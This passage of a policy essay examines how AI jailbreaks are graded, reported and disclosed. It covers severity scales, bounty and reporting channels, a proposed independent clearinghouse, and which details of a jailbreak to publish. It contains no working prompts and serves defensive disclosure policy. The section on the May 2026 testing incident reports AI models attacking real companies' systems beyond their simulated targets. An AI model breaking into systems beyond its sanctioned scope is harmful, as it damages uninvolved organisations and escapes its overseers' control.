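Anthropic modelled its scale on CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the idea but warns that organisations have relied too heavily on CVSS scores. A flaw can score high even if no attacker is using it and the affected computer is not connected to the internet. According to Resilient Cyber, CISA no longer bases its repair deadlines for American government agencies on CVSS and now uses a method that accounts for such circumstances.

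Resilient Cyber makes a similar complaint about jailbreaks. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that can change a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot, and none of Anthropic's four axes records the difference. This is a serious gap for a company deciding how to protect its own agents. It matters less when the worry is that a user will ask for help with a cyberattack, because that user will use the answer somewhere else.

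Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies owning a scale that grades their own products. It would prefer the scale to belong to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI. The article's author helped to found that project and acknowledges the bias. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style rating, based on capability gain, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. A common scale would stop each company from using its own definition of "severe", but companies would still grade their own models' failures.

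Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a check that would work with any of these scales. Developers could still grade reports, but a finder who disagreed could appeal to an independent expert. To overrule the expert, the developer would need its leadership's approval and would have to count the case in published statistics, so the public could see if it regularly marked jailbreaks down.

### Where a finder can send a jailbreak

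The channel closest to coordinated disclosure is the one Anthropic opened on HackerOne in July 2026 for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and send it to other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. It does pay for reports to its biological and chemical programme, but participants must keep their findings confidential.

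Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the freer channel just after the government forced it to suspend Fable 5. The subject may also matter. News of a cybersecurity jailbreak can help people who defend computer systems look for the same flaws and patch them, whereas few readers could do much with the news that a model will help with a chemical weapon.

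Low or no pay has its own risk. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may have a reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market. An unpaid channel will attract people who want credit or a safer model, but it offers little incentive to those who mainly want money.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks users to report bad answers from within the product instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and could not describe the technique that produced it. They could also use a form for legal complaints, on which Google warns that it may take no action.

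Google is partly right about the work involved, because nobody knows how to make a model refuse every harmful request. But a developer can often block a particular technique without solving that problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples, and Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in less than three weeks. A developer needs details of the technique to do this, and a thumbs-down doesn't provide them.

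If Google were right that repairs take years, it would also have less reason to ask finders for silence. Transluce's policy separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws largely by whether a fix is feasible. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, give malicious people meaningful help in the near term, and have a specific fix that the developer can feasibly make. Transluce puts universal jailbreaks and the most serious cyber and biological weaknesses in this group and generally tells the developer about them first.

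Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing behavioural flaws such as flattery, deception, manipulation and hate speech. It considers whether the developer is likely to fix the problem during a private period and whether publication would help people choose safer products. Knowing that a model habitually flatters its users is of little use to an attacker, but a family choosing a chatbot for a teenager would want to know straight away.

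Some flaws fit neither group well. A universal jailbreak of an open-weight model can be extremely dangerous and still have no fix, because nobody can recall the copies. Transluce makes an exception for information that would do more harm than good, and says it may apply to open-weight models. Under its other exceptions, developers that do not offer researchers a safe harbour or that have a record of retaliating against them may get no advance warning.

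Transluce may also hold back some of the prompts it used, to test the repair with prompts the developer has not seen. This is a good reason for partial secrecy, because a patch may block only the reported examples. Xie and Feng could not have had this reason.

0DIN, a company that collects reports of AI flaws, publishes short summaries of some jailbreaks, giving the general kind of trick and a severity rating but not the prompts. When 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 reports, another 767 (89% of the total) were hidden. Customers can pay to see the hidden reports, and 0DIN advertises "hundreds of days of early access". Early access may help customers protect their systems, but selling it gives 0DIN a commercial reason to keep reports hidden after developers have fixed the flaws.

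### One problem, four announcements

When a flaw affects several companies, they also have to decide who speaks first. In May 2026 Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, ran exercises in which models attacked simulated companies. The tests should have been offline, but OpenAI explains that a setup mistake left them connected to the internet, and models attacked real systems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in one exercise OpenAI's models were given an invented company as a target but hacked a live website that happened to have the same name. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies.

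Irregular told the developers about the issue in late July. Anthropic announced its case within days, and OpenAI followed on 4 August. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) shows that Meta's case was public by 7 August. Google did not confirm its case until September. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular then confirmed that all four companies had disclosed parts of the same issue.

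The staggered announcements misled people about what had happened. Readers who followed the news in August had reason to suspect that four companies had separately lost control of their models. Constantin points out that this would be evidence about what the models can do, whereas one badly configured test is mainly evidence about a supplier. The models had still broken into real systems, so the badly configured test is only a partly reassuring explanation.

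This was an accident during testing, not a jailbreak. Irregular said in August that no issues remained open, so Google's silence probably did not expose anyone to another attack. A jailbreak that worked on four companies' models would be more dangerous to announce in this way, because the first company to publish would show attackers what to try on the other three. A company that had not finished its repair would have no say in when that happened.

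The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks. The agreement could also let them settle on one date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether they share much information or none. People outside the member companies who find a jailbreak also need a way to have it shared under the agreement.

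In July 2026 researchers from six American universities, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. Someone who finds a flaw can use it without first working out which companies are affected and whom to contact at each. The project is at an early stage, and like CERT/CC it depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

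### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent organisation for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year, check the senders' identities, and grade each jailbreak on a common scale with help from outside specialists. It would then tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time and set a limited embargo. Afterwards the finder could publish with credit and receive a bounty, and the organisation would publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

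With such an organisation, Barton-Cooper would have received more than an automatic reply about the jailbreak he sent to xAI, and four companies with the same problem would have had one date for announcing it. The published repair times would also put some pressure on slow developers, without anyone having to release a prompt.

The clearinghouse would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. Anyone it told about a jailbreak could also leak the method. If 20 companies and agencies received a method and each had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by first finding out which models a jailbreak affects and telling only their developers, but then it would need time to test each report. The backlog in reviewing software flaws found by Anthropic's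 models suggests that careful checking could become a bottleneck.

A common embargo also has to suit developers that work at different speeds. Waiting for the slowest one delays information that users of the other models could safely have had, but ending the embargo earlier exposes the slowest developer's model. A fixed limit seems better, because developers would otherwise have little reason to hurry, and the clearinghouse could still leave the method out of what it published.

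Telling governments is useful if they can warn people or press a developer to act. But a government might keep a jailbreak for its own intelligence work, or force a company to suspend a widely used model, as the American government did with Fable 5. A finder who fears either outcome might not report the jailbreak. The identity checks would deter others, including people who use a pseudonym, such as Pliny the Liberator.

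Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect AI developers to understate the severity of jailbreaks when they do their own grading. A clearinghouse might feel some of the same pressure, because those developers would pay for it. Publishing the statistics would help, since outsiders could at least notice if severe ratings became suspiciously rare.

Companies may also not want to receive the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's keeping a record of its models' dangers "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A developer can protect itself a little by leaving an email unanswered, but it would struggle much more to deny knowing about a jailbreak that an independent organisation had sent it on a recorded date. This would make some companies reluctant to join, but it would benefit the public because ignoring a report would no longer be the safer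 course.

For jailbreaks that affect several companies, the proposal looks better on balance than the present arrangements, because no single developer can coordinate its rivals. The case is weaker when a jailbreak affects one model and its developer answers promptly, because the finder can write to the developer directly, and involving a third party adds delay and another possible leak.

### What "full publication" can mean

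Someone who finds a jailbreak can release some of the information and withhold the rest, though people often argue as if the only choices were to publish it or not.

| Information | Who needs it | Why not release it |
|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists | Customers, governments and the public | It attracts other people to search for one |
| Which models it affects | Customers choosing a model, and other developers | It shows attackers where to look |
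| The class of weakness | Developers of similar models, and researchers | It narrows an attacker's search |
| Success rates | Customers, regulators and researchers | They show which attacks are worth the effort |
| The method | Affected developers and trusted testers, and later other researchers | Attackers can write their own prompts from it |
| The prompts | Affected developers, and testers who check the repair | Anyone can copy them, without any skill |
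| The harmful outputs | A few specialists who judge how dangerous they are | They can stay dangerous after the repair |

Organisations already choose different rows. 0DIN publishes the class of weakness for some jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* names the models that FAR.AI broke and estimates what each break would cost, the information a customer comparing models most needs. It came out with a proposed minimum standard for safeguards, made up of defences that some developers already use, so a company near the bottom of the leaderboard could see that it had a problem and what its rivals had done about it.

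Jailbreak success rates deserve more attention than they usually get. Nearly every model has been jailbroken, so customers need the rate to tell a model that fails once in a thousand tries from one that fails every time. Attackers who read the rate would still have to find the technique.

The case for also releasing the method and the prompts is stronger than developers tend to admit. Small companies and people who host open-weight models are unlikely to receive private warnings, and they need real examples to train their own classifiers. Outside researchers need the prompts to test whether a developer's fix works. Trail of Bits could find the mistakes in Google's quantum proof only because Google had published the checking code, and a jailbreak report that nobody else can test may contain undetected mistakes too.

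Secrecy may also hinder attackers less than it appears to. FAR.AI built its successful jailbreaks mostly from published material. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and to plan attacks. If such groups already have working techniques, withholding another mainly keeps defenders from learning about it.

But a group that has to train its members would also benefit from a prompt that needs no training. The argument for full publication is therefore strongest for models with weak safeguards, where attackers can easily find another jailbreak, and for methods that every affected developer has already blocked. It is weakest for a working universal jailbreak of a well-protected model, because publishing the prompt could give attackers something they could not get any other way. The finder of a jailbreak for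 an open-weight model cannot wait for a complete repair, but a cybersecurity jailbreak may still become safe to publish once ordinary tools can do the same work, as happened with Log4Shell.

None of these arguments applies to the harmful outputs. A developer can block a prompt within days, but accurate instructions for making a chemical weapon still work after the repair. Nobody needs to read them to choose a model, and a developer can train a classifier without anyone publishing them. Xie and Feng could safely publish the output of their attack, two colliding messages, and had to consider only whether to publish the method. Someone who finds a jailbreak may eventually be able to publish the method, but should keep the most dangerous answers private permanently.
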